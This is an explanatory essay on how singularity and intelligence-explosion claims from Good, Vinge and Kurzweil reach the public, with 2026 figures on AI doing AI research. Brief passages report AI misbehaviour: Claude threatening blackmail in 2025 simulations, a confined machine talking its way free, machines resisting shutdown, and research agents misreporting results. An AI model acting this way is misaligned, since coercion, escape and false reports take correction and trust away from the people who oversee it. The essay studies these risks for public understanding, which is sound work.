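# Explaining the Technological Singularity to Non-Specialists: How Long-Term AI Predictions Reach Policymakers, Scholars and the Public

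## What the singularity claims say, and why the word confuses people

The technological singularity is a predicted point or period at which superhuman intelligence makes change too fast or too deep for people to foresee. The idea took shape among mathematicians in the 1950s and 1960s. It reached a wide public through a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, and a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In the best-known version, machines come to think better than people and build still better machines, and the world changes faster than anyone can follow. Other versions involve enhanced humans instead of machines, or rest on the general acceleration of technology. All these versions share a name, so someone who says the singularity is near and someone who calls it nonsense may well have different events in mind.

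The word goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993) quotes the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and adds that von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary progress rather than superhuman intelligence, which entered the argument a few years later.

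### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Irving John Good, a British mathematician, supplied the core of the argument. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than its makers could, and that machine could design a better one again. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Most writers now call such a machine a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking. "Intelligence explosion" still means a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, with each round making the next one easier.

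Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In a 1959 IBM lecture, which Stafforini quotes, Good had already written that the explosion might bring a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Vinge quotes Good's conclusion in full, but some others leave out the condition. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, prints the passage at the head of a section and stops after the words about the last invention, replacing Good's comma with a full stop. A page of quotations at organism.earth cuts the sentence at the same place.

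Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. No one did, and the next forecaster was more careful about dates.

Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, wrote the 1993 essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He saw four routes: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He based the forecast largely on the steady progress of computer hardware. Enthusiasts had already been promising the same thing for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came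 before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge expected so drastic a change by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments at much higher speeds would be as different from us as we are from the lower animals, and they could create more intelligent successors in even less time. Vinge held that our models of the world no longer apply past that point.

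In the same essay, Vinge considers how all this might fail to happen. He mentions the philosophical arguments of Roger Penrose and John Searle against thinking machines, then raises the more practical worry that single neurons may compute far more than most researchers believed. In that case, the hardware of the early 1990s might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Design work would then grow too complex to automate, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and the singularity would never happen.

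Kurzweil defines the singularity as a period when technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that human life changes irreversibly. He expects its central feature to be a merger of human thinking with technology. He attributes the singularity to his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that each advance in information technology makes the next stage easier to design. Progress therefore grows exponentially, by repeated multiplication, while people intuitively expect steady addition. On Kurzweil's figures, the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, which multiplies it by about a thousand over a century. He therefore predicts some 20,000 years' worth of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the pace of 2000, compared with about twenty years' worth in the twentieth.

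The date people associate with Kurzweil, 2045, is easy to misread because he expects machines to match people much sooner. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical study, quotes his repeated claim that by 2029 an AI will do everything any human being can do. That corresponds roughly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. Kurzweil does not count this as the singularity. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), he calls matching human intelligence, and even the early merger with machines, "just the precursor". For him, the singularity comes when the nonbiological intelligence created in a single year is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

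AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the forecast by a group that studies AI predictions, reconstructs how Kurzweil arrived at 2045. He rules out the early 2030s because intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly enough, but thinks it will have by the mid-2040s. The date is therefore the point at which the curve reaches a level he judged sufficient, and one could defend a threshold of a million or a trillion as well as a billion. Kurzweil repeats the date in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), and he told the radio programme Science Friday that he was sticking with it.

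By late 2026, with four years left in Vinge's window, AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research under human supervision. The strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Evaluators track this with a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

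### What careful accounts share, and where they split

Amnon Eden of the Sapience Project, a London think tank, tried to sort out these claims for policymakers in *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016). The paper draws on conference sessions in 2009 and 2010 and on *Singularity Hypotheses*, the book of essays and rebuttals that grew out of them. Eden recalls that by 2009 the accounts disagreed so much about causes, timescale and even the kind of superintelligence involved that critics could fairly ask whether the idea was coherent.

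He answers that every careful account of a singularity by the mid-twenty-first century has three parts. The first is superintelligence, minds so far beyond ours that IQ scores stop measuring anything useful. The second is acceleration, the ever faster growth of some quantity. The third is discontinuity, a turning point in human history that may take a few hours in some accounts and decades in others.

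This test excludes a forecast that merely promises better gadgets, but two accounts can both pass it while agreeing on little, because the quantity that accelerates is intelligence in Good, computation per dollar in Kurzweil and economic growth in other authors. Discontinuity also fits Kurzweil only in a special sense. He writes that from a mathematical point of view there is "no discontinuity, no rupture"; the curve is so steep that it looks like a break to people who have not enhanced themselves. Eden reports an objection to discontinuity from the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to rank the coming step above earlier leaps in complexity.

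Eden thinks a worse problem for public debate is that one word names two opposite events. In the singularity of artificial intelligence (AI), software reaches and then surpasses human intelligence. Writers who describe this event often fear it, and many treat it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the singularity of intelligence amplification (IA), technology raises human intelligence, and our descendants overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Writers who describe this second event usually welcome it. Eden sums up the choice as "AI or IA?" and says that the ambiguity has caused endless confusion and helped to deprive the debate of legitimacy.

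He is right that the two events differ, but the texts do not divide so neatly between them. Vinge introduced intelligence amplification as a contrast to AI and hoped it would be safer, but he had given up that hope by the end of the essay. A reader of the draft had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that evolution has left humans with a deadly view of competition, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder. Kurzweil, whom Eden cites for the amplification story, also describes machines rewriting their own source code in a cycle that unaided people cannot follow, and he calls the whole epoch neither utopian nor dystopian. A journalist who blends the two singularities in an article about Kurzweil may therefore have read him accurately.

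Nine years before Eden's report, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the same material by argument instead of outcome. For each school of thought, he stated a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
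| Event horizon | Minds that surpass ours will make a future stranger than most science fiction | Predicting a smarter mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology; technology that raises intelligence closes the loop | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, up to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

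The schools line up roughly with Eden's acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Yudkowsky agrees with Eden on the core claims, since he thinks they support one another, but he adds that the strong claims tend to contradict each other. His example is a forecaster who extends today's curve of computing power beyond the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. Nobody can make that prediction if the event-horizon school is right, and the curve is far too slow if the explosion school is right, because improvement would by then run at the speed of transistors.

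Kurzweil's timetable puts human-level machines at 2029 and then extends the same curve for another sixteen years. He argues that the shift from biological to machine intelligence allows the trend to continue after people can no longer keep up. That explains why the curve need not flatten, but not why it should keep the same slope, which is the assumption Yudkowsky disputes.

The schools also cut across Eden's split between AI and IA. Yudkowsky illustrates the explosion with people who use the added intelligence from brain-computer interfaces to design the next generation of interfaces, so the loop of self-improvement can include humans.

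### The black hole

Sources disagree about where the name comes from. *Machines of Loving Grace* derives it from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down. Kurzweil's example is y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero and has no value at zero. Eden thinks the name comes from black holes. The singularity is the centre of a black hole, where theory gives an infinite density and the normal laws of physics stop working. It is surrounded by the event horizon, a boundary from behind which nothing can escape, including light. An outside observer cannot see past the horizon, just as people living before the technological singularity supposedly cannot see what lies beyond it.

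The black hole comparison conveys vividly that we cannot know what comes next, but it also misleads. Writers confuse the singularity at the centre of a black hole with the edge, beyond which we cannot see and on which the argument depends. A press article excerpted in ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are*, for example, describes Vinge as comparing the moment to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole". The word also suggests infinity, and Kurzweil has had to reject that reading in both books. In 2005 he wrote that growth rates would remain finite, and in 2024 that he uses the term as a metaphor for our present inability to comprehend such a radical shift.

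The claim of total ignorance is also doubtful. Kurzweil points out that physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without entering one, and he thinks people can reason about the singularity in the same way. In practice Vinge does this too, writing for pages about what superhuman minds might be like and how they might treat us. An event horizon is also a definite line that nothing can cross back over, so the comparison suits a single event better than a transition lasting decades, and it makes the outcome sound settled in advance.

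Perhaps the most serious drawback of the black hole comparison is that it doesn't explain how a singularity would happen. Someone can understand black holes perfectly and still not know why intelligence should build on itself or what could stop it, which are the parts of the claim a sceptical listener would want to examine.

### The confusion in print

Eden cites two press articles that mix up the AI and IA singularities. One is a *Guardian* profile of Kurzweil from February 2014. The lines under its headline, which Climateer Investing's *Kurzweil* (2014) reproduces, describe the singularity as a Terminator-like moment when artificial intelligence overtakes human thinking. Below them is a photograph of a robot from the *Terminator* films, which depict a war that Kurzweil does not predict. The caption describes him as optimistic about the implications for humans. The body of the article, which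 beSpacific excerpts, then uses the same word for a welcome event, the moment when men and machines converge.

The other article, from *Ars Technica* in 2015, set out to debunk myths about AI. Eden says it also confuses the two, but he quotes nothing from it, so his claim is hard to assess. He is more convincing on films. He argues that after *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, the word came to stand for malevolent machines, whereas most serious authors worry about a superintelligence that is indifferent to people, as road builders are to an anthill.

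Yudkowsky describes a further stage of decay, which he calls the "dreaded fourth meaning". Someone reads a blog post about a newspaper article about the singularity, misses all three arguments, and concludes that some nerds have founded a religion. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* comes close to this. It suggests that people in power may ignore the singularity because they recognise it as science fiction, proposed by a science-fiction writer and presented in the genre's imagery. Vinge did write science fiction, but Good's argument appeared a generation earlier in a series of technical volumes on computing and does not depend on any imagery.

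Friendly retellings also drift from Kurzweil's claims. A 2025 review for the Cato Institute stays close to his text, describing people who augment themselves around 2045 with computing power millions of times beyond what biology provides. In Metatrends' admiring newsletter *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* (2026), AI surpasses all human intelligence combined in 2045 and begins to improve itself. This version turns Kurzweil's merger of people and machines into a victory of machines over people. It also delays the start of self-improvement until 2045, when Kurzweil expects that cycle to be running well before then.

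In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened his blog post *The Gentle Singularity* with the sentence "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). He did not define the event horizon, and journalists supplied their own definitions. A news report reposted by Prophecy Update as *OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks we may have already passed the point* (2025) described the singularity as the point where AI has surpassed human intelligence and is effectively no longer under people's control, and said this point may already have passed. Altman had written nothing about lost control, and had described superintelligence as something humanity was close to building. Kahn (2025), in the *Fortune* article *Past the event horizon?*, took the phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. The post gives more support to this reading, because Altman calls the use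 of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he adds that this is different from an AI system updating its own code entirely by itself.

Altman's singularity has little of the discontinuity that Eden describes. It happens "bit by bit", along one smooth curve that always looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back. Vinge, by contrast, wrote that the change might come in the blink of an eye.

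### AGI and superintelligence take over

The same post has "singularity" in its title, but in the text Altman uses that word twice and "superintelligence" five times. Public debate has also shifted mostly to "superintelligence" and "AGI", though the change is hard to measure.

Researchers had begun to distance themselves from the word "singularity" long before. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) opened a chapter on the intelligence explosion by listing what they were not claiming, because the public associated the word with ideas they would not defend. For instance, they declined to tell scenarios, which are detailed stories of possible futures, meant to explore and not necessarily to predict. They pointed out that a story with many steps can be improbable even if every step is probable. The Singularity Institute, which had sent speakers to Eden's sessions in 2009, later renamed itself the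 Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The replacements are hardly more exact. New Savanna (2022), a blog that examined the history of "AGI", quotes the researcher Ben Goertzel conceding that intelligence is a vague idea and that no real intelligence will ever be totally general. The blog concludes that the term expressed an aspiration and never referred to a particular technology. It also quotes Jack Clark, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2022 that nobody has a precise definition of "AGI" and that it works more like a shibboleth, a word that shows which group the speaker belongs to. The blog considers "the Singularity" a shibboleth too.

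The newer terms, AGI and superintelligence, describe a kind of machine, while "singularity" described what happens to the world. They have fewer unhelpful associations with films, and a listener can at least ask whether a given system qualifies. But neither term includes acceleration or a break in history, so a speaker who wants to convey Good's argument has to explain the self-improvement loop separately, and can easily forget to.

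The older term "singularity" now appears mostly in writing about Kurzweil, though Altman is a notable exception. Hot Air's commentary *Is The Singularity Here?* (February 2026) returns to its author's newspaper review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, which described the singularity as the time when present-day predictions are likely to be very wrong. The Cato review and the Metatrends newsletter are also about Kurzweil.

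### What a lay account has to keep

A retelling for non-specialists can leave out a lot and still be faithful, as long as it keeps the four things that make up the technical content of the claim.

- **The definition.** A listener should learn whether the speaker means machines that outgrow people, people who enhance themselves, or a general speeding up of technology.
- **The mechanism, with its conditions.** In Good's case this is the loop of machines designing machines, along with the proviso that the first one is docile.
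- **The uncertainty.** Good's "more probable than not" and Vinge's window from 2005 to 2030 both tell an audience how firmly the author holds the forecast.
- **The strongest objection.** Vinge supplied one against himself, that design work might become too complex to automate.

An account that contains these four elements can still vary a good deal in its framing, the speaker's choice of words and emphasis. It may sound hopeful or alarmed.

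The ArtsJournal article shows how the test works. Its two sentences on Vinge give a rough definition of the singularity as a boundary beyond which the old rules no longer apply, with minds as unknowable to us as our civilisation is to a goldfish. They mention more powerful computers but not the step in which intelligent machines build more intelligent ones. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The article reports this as a prediction that a new superintelligence would emerge by 2030, and it leaves out his reasons why it might never happen. Adding "between 2005 and 2030, if at all" would have conveyed both the range and the doubt in a few words.

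## Explaining how an intelligence explosion would work

Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, fits into one short equation. The equation is useful even to people who will never show it to an audience, because it contains a condition that most retellings drop. Let I stand for the capability of AI systems and dI/dt for the speed at which it grows. Then:

dI/dt = c · I^p

The number c sets the initial speed of progress, and p sets how strongly capability speeds up its own growth. If p is 0, capability rises by the same amount every year, however good AI becomes. Any p above 0 means that progress speeds up as AI improves, but that alone is not enough for an explosion. The table shows this for three values of p, with capability starting at 1 and c set to 0.1 a year.

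| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability after 2 years | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| After 5 years | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| After 9 years | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| After 10 years | 2.3 | 2.7 | infinite |
| Time taken by the first doubling | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5 years |
| Time taken by the second doubling | 11.7 years | 6.9 years | 2.5 years |

Only the p = 2 column reaches infinity, which happens at some date only if p is above 1. Chips, energy or something else would run short first, so the infinity is not a forecast. The equation will have stopped describing anything real by year 10.

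The early rows matter more for public argument. After two years the three cases lie within about 3% of one another, and no existing measure of AI capability is that exact. After five years the p = 2 curve is ahead at 2.0, but an observer would not know c either, and a p = 1 curve with c = 0.14 reaches the same level. These two curves separate clearly only later. By year 9 the p = 1 curve is at about 3.5 and the p = 2 curve is at 10. A few years of data therefore hardly distinguish steady growth from growth that is about to become explosive, so "there is no sign of an explosion yet" and "the curve is already bending upwards" are both weak arguments.

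In plain words, an intelligence explosion happens if each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. If every doubling takes equally long, growth is exponential, and if each takes longer than the last, AI keeps improving but never explodes. This explanation leaves out the timescale and the warning about early data, but it includes the condition for an explosion. The more common explanation, that AI will help to build better AI, leaves out that condition, because it is true in all three cases. With p = 0.5, for example, capability rises by 0.10 a year at the start and by 0.15 a year after ten years. AI is speeding up AI research, yet each doubling still takes longer than the last. A listener who hears only that AI helps to build AI learns that p is above 0, but may conclude that it is above 1.

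For an audience that dislikes equations and doublings, a savings account can illustrate the idea. An account that always pays 10% behaves like p = 1. If the bank raises the rate as the balance grows, to 20% when the money has doubled and 40% when it has quadrupled, the account behaves like p = 2. If the bank instead cuts the rate to 7% and then 5% at the same two points, it behaves like p = 0.5. The comparison preserves the condition well, but money in an account grows without any work by its owner, whereas AI research needs people, chips and experiments, and any of these can delay it.

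### Walsh's objections to the start of the loop

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016), an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, collects the main objections to how an intelligence explosion is supposed to work. He expects machines to surpass people within a few decades, but he doubts that runaway growth will occur and thinks we may have to program superhuman AI "painfully ourselves".

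Walsh begins with two mathematical quibbles. He points out that the technological singularity is usually not a singularity in the mathematical sense, since many proponents claim only exponential growth, which always stays finite. This is the difference between the p = 2 and p = 1 columns, and Walsh is right that people blur it. An exponential trend alone gives no reason to expect a break at any particular date.

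His other quibble is that whether intelligence "takes off" depends on how one measures it, since exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Proponents can answer that the p = 2 curve still goes to infinity in year 10 on that scale. But some other scale would straighten that curve too, so he can still ask anyone who announces a take-off to name the unit.

Several of Walsh's objections concern whether the loop would start. Adapting an idea of Vinge's, he remarks that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. This counts against forecasts that rest on faster hardware alone, but less so against Good's argument, in which the machine designs a better successor because it is a better designer.

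Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be a tipping point, when it is one part of a spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human. Proponents reply that people are special because only they can design new intelligence. Walsh answers that this assumes without proof that people are intelligent enough to start the process. His objection holds against the usual wording of the argument, but the argument does not depend on human-level intelligence. It requires a machine that can do AI research, at whatever level of general intelligence that becomes possible, and the equation contains no threshold.

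One of the strongest objections, in Walsh's view, is that being good at a task differs from being good at getting better at it. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote that soon after machine learning produced a human-level AI, people would probably improve the learning algorithm and so go beyond that level. Walsh sees no reason to expect this to happen soon. By 2016 neural networks had transformed speech recognition but had contributed nothing to the design of neural networks. He adds that people, too, learn new skills far more easily than they learn to learn, and that average IQ has risen only slowly over a century.

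### What AI now does in AI research

Ten years later, this is the most outdated of the objections. The speech recognisers of 2016 did one job, but today's models write code and plan experiments, which is largely what AI research consists of.

In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published figures on AI's role in its own AI research and development. It used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4 in 26% of this work by August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached AL5.

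Anthropic derived these numbers from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI systems grade AI work is risky. The argument also depends on how fast the work gets done, and these numbers measure only the share of it that AI does.

METR, an independent evaluator, worked inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 to estimate it. Globaia reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. This fits reasonably well with Anthropic's own August risk report, which, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises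 AI Risk Concerns* (2026), described the gain from AI assistance as significant but less than a doubling. In terms of the equation, p is now above zero, though not necessarily above 1.

Fast assistants do not necessarily make research fast. If writing code is half the work of a project and becomes instantaneous, the project finishes only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. How much faster staff must work to double overall progress is disputed. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that about five times as fast would be enough. Redwood reads Anthropic's estimate as implying something like forty times.

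*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research judgement, is the closest thing to a test of Walsh's objection. It gave 20 models eight unpublished AI research problems. Each model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best expert on each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best experts, meaning that it reached a given score with less than half the computing time, though the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

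That looks like the p = 2 column, but only when progress is measured by efficiency. When Jaffe and Sherburn scored the same runs by the quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, they found a doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. The difference is a good example of Walsh's complaint about scales. Efficiency is probably the better unit if experiments are the bottleneck in research, and final quality if new ideas are.

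The acceleration also came as a sudden change of slope rather than a gradually steepening curve. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a similar earlier jump, in which the best score on its general index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. Epoch notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new method like this raises c. It may have little to do with AI improving AI, though the graph of scores would look much the same as if it did.

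TasteVal has other limits that matter for the loop. A model labelled 540 of the AI systems' final submissions for novelty and classed none as having a component new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, so the eight well-defined problems may be a poor test of inventiveness. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

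The models also never had to choose which problem to work on. *rTaste* (2026), which does make agents choose what to test, points this out and cites other research in which agents often failed to complete experiments or reported results that did not match their code. Performance on smaller decisions is improving. In an internal Anthropic test described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched human researchers' judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

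### Objections to the loop continuing

In his remaining objections, Walsh grants that the loop might start but argues that it would not get far. Improvements may bring diminishing returns. If each generation of AI improves by half as much as the one before, the gains add up as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, and the system never gets beyond twice its original intelligence, however many times it improves.

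The p = 2 column contains the same halving series as Walsh's example, but applies it to time instead of capability. The doublings take 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into 10 years. In Walsh's example, each improvement in capability is half the size of the last, so infinitely many improvements add up to only one doubling. A speaker who says "each step is half the last" therefore has to specify whether the time or the improvement is shrinking, because the first leads to an explosion and the second to a standstill.

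Walsh's example also shows a gap in the equation, which sets no ceiling on capability for any value of p. Even at p = 0.5, capability eventually passes every level. Representing a real limit would require a term that slows growth as the limit approaches, which produces an S-shaped curve. According to The Decoder, Anthropic includes such a stall as one of three possible futures, either because the curves flatten or because energy and chips run short, but thinks it unlikely because no flattening is visible so far. That is weak evidence, since the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential.

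Other limits are more fundamental. No machine can beat the laws of physics, and no amount of computing power can solve a problem that mathematicians have shown to be undecidable. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to any limit, or that the limit is far beyond it. He also concedes that the theory of hard problems mostly concerns worst cases, which practical methods often avoid. Human researchers face the same barriers, so these limits don't show whether machines could far surpass people.

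Walsh also borrows the "complexity brake" from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft. Allen thought that each advance in understanding the mind would require more specialised knowledge than the last, so the problems would get harder faster than the tools got better. This amounts to a claim that p is too small, and economists have begun to quantify it. Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2026), whose model Jaffe and Sherburn use, study the conditions under which progress in AI software would sustain itself. They estimate that each extra point on Epoch's capability index would have to raise effective research effort by about 17%. The productivity gains that companies report come to only about 9% a point.

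When Jaffe and Sherburn then add the benefit of better-chosen experiments, the loop sustains itself over most of the range Cunningham considers plausible. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the TasteVal trend continues and holds at the scale of the leading laboratories, that AI directs every experiment, and that no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only under the more favourable half of Cunningham's estimates, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Diminishing returns remain the best objection to an explosion, but the dispute is now about measurable quantities that are fairly close to the threshold for a self-sustaining loop.

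### Paperclips, brooms and sea minks

Hardly anyone explains this mechanism to a lay audience. Speakers turn to familiar stories instead, and the best-known ones are about what happens after machines have become very powerful. These stories support claims about danger and loss of control, but they don't explain why gains in capability should lead to further gains, which is the step that Walsh disputes.

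The paperclip factory example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Eden quotes. Well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and its top goal becomes making paperclips. It then turns the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The story illustrates that great intelligence does not guarantee sensible aims, and that almost any aim, pursued without limit, uses up things people need. It is misleading about how the mistake would happen, because nobody writes a single top goal into a present-day language model. The model's tendencies emerge from training on enormous numbers of examples, and developers have trouble finding out exactly what they are. The absurdity of paperclips makes the example memorable, but it also leads many people to conclude that a machine so stupid could not be dangerous.

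In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a pupil enchants a broom to fetch water but does not know the spell that stops it. When he chops the broom in two, both halves carry water. Eden prefers this story to the *Terminator* films because the disaster follows from carelessness with a powerful force. The premise worth conveying is that the broom does exactly what the apprentice asked for. The story also includes some growth, though the brooms only multiply and never improve. It differs from the case that worries AI researchers because the sorcerer comes home and stops the brooms, while in their case nobody more powerful would be there to step in.

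Eden uses the tale to support his conclusion that AI is essentially as risky as any other powerful technology, and he quotes Isaac Asimov on safety features such as hammer handles and switches that cut the current. This is hard to reconcile with other parts of his report, such as Vinge's example of a confined, fast-thinking machine that gives its captors "helpful advice" that would also set it free. The loop matters for safety because it could make a machine better at escaping control, and the comparison with ordinary tools leaves this out.

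Eden also compares the relationship between a superintelligence and humans to that between humans and other species. We keep pigs in cramped cages for bacon, and hunters wiped out the sea mink without intending to. These cases differ from that of the road builders and the anthill, because we use the pigs and overused the minks, while the ants are merely in the way. All three show that a species can suffer terribly because of a more intelligent one that bears it no ill will.

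The comparison fails where people have most influence, because we build, train and test AI systems before release, and pigs had no such control over us. Evolution also gave people appetites, including a taste for pork, whereas a machine would have only the aims its training produced. Eden also claims that a wider gap in intelligence means more indifference. This is doubtful even in our treatment of animals, since people protect some species and destroy others that are just as intelligent.

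### Why careful authors write of indifference

None of the three stories involves an evil machine, and most serious authors don't rely on one either. Explaining the danger by malice means assuming that a machine would develop hatred, resentment or a wish to dominate for no stated reason, whereas indifference requires only that the machine's aims leave out something people value. Indifference is the better explanation because it needs fewer assumptions. It is also more worrying, because removing hatred from the machine would make nobody safer.

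A superintelligence can be indifferent in this sense even if it has good intentions. Eden mentions one that wants to make people happy but knows too little about what they care about, and so puts everyone on hallucinogenic drugs. A machine without malice can also behave in ways that look hostile. Eden cites the argument that almost any machine with a goal may try to preserve itself, because it cannot reach its goal after someone has switched it off.

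Eden's 2016 claim that human traits would not appear in machines by themselves is dated, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of threats, lies and revenge. In simulations that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair to his wife and superiors, and models from several companies behaved in similar ways. This can be explained without hatred, since the models have learned how people act in such stories. But a speaker who promises an audience that AI has nothing human about it will struggle to explain such behavior when it makes the news.

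"Indifferent" also has a drawback, because it can suggest someone who notices us and doesn't care. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that people see minds almost everywhere. In a classic experiment, viewers of a film of moving triangles and circles described chases, fights and escapes. Grammar may reinforce the habit, since a verb such as "says" presents its subject as a speaker. A drier wording, such as "nothing in the system's goals protects people", avoids this problem but is harder to remember.

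### Does human-like language change minds?

Critics often assume that anthropomorphic language distorts what the public thinks about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a study from New York University and Boston University. Between January and May 2026, they collected 900 responses from people in the United States with no background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of three articles, seven or eight pages in all.

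Four of the packets formed two pairs, one about large language models and the other about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Within each pair the content was the same, but one version described AI in human terms and the other avoided doing so. To remove the human terms, the editors changed verbs associated with people and reworded sentences so that people used the AI as a tool. In one text about language models, for example, they changed a statement that nobody understands "how they think" to refer to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth packet, called Doomsday, contained unedited extracts about catastrophic risks, including Anthropic's account of the blackmail simulations.

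After each article, participants answered three comprehension questions without being able to look back. Hou and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than seven correct answers out of nine, which left 815 responses, 97 of them from Doomsday readers.

The human-like wording made almost no difference. The researchers compared 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. They used Bayes factors, which express how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence and one above 10 is strong. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured "no effect" for 12 of the 13 outcomes, with factors between about 4 and 9, and was inconclusive for the other. The evidence for language models alone was weaker, favouring "no effect"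 for seven outcomes and inconclusive for the other six.

The Doomsday packet, by contrast, did change opinions, which shows that the method could detect a change. On five-point scales, its readers' average rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points (Bayes factor about 147,000), and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points (Bayes factor 37).

The Doomsday packet, which was largely about losing control of AI, may well have raised its readers' fear of losing control. Their average score fell by 0.14, a change Hou and colleagues class as inconclusive, but the questions probably explain the fall. Before reading, participants judged mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they judged much stronger ones, such as that people may become unable to switch AI off. Agreement fell in every group, by between 0.29 and 0.75 points among readers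 of the four neutral packets. Doomsday readers started at about the same level as the other groups and ended higher than any of them. The published test cannot show whether the packet raised concern, because it compares Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers.

The comprehension filter creates a smaller problem. It removed 38 of the 200 people who read about language models in plain technical language, but 25 of the 200 who read the human-like version. The remaining groups may therefore differ slightly in ways other than what they read.

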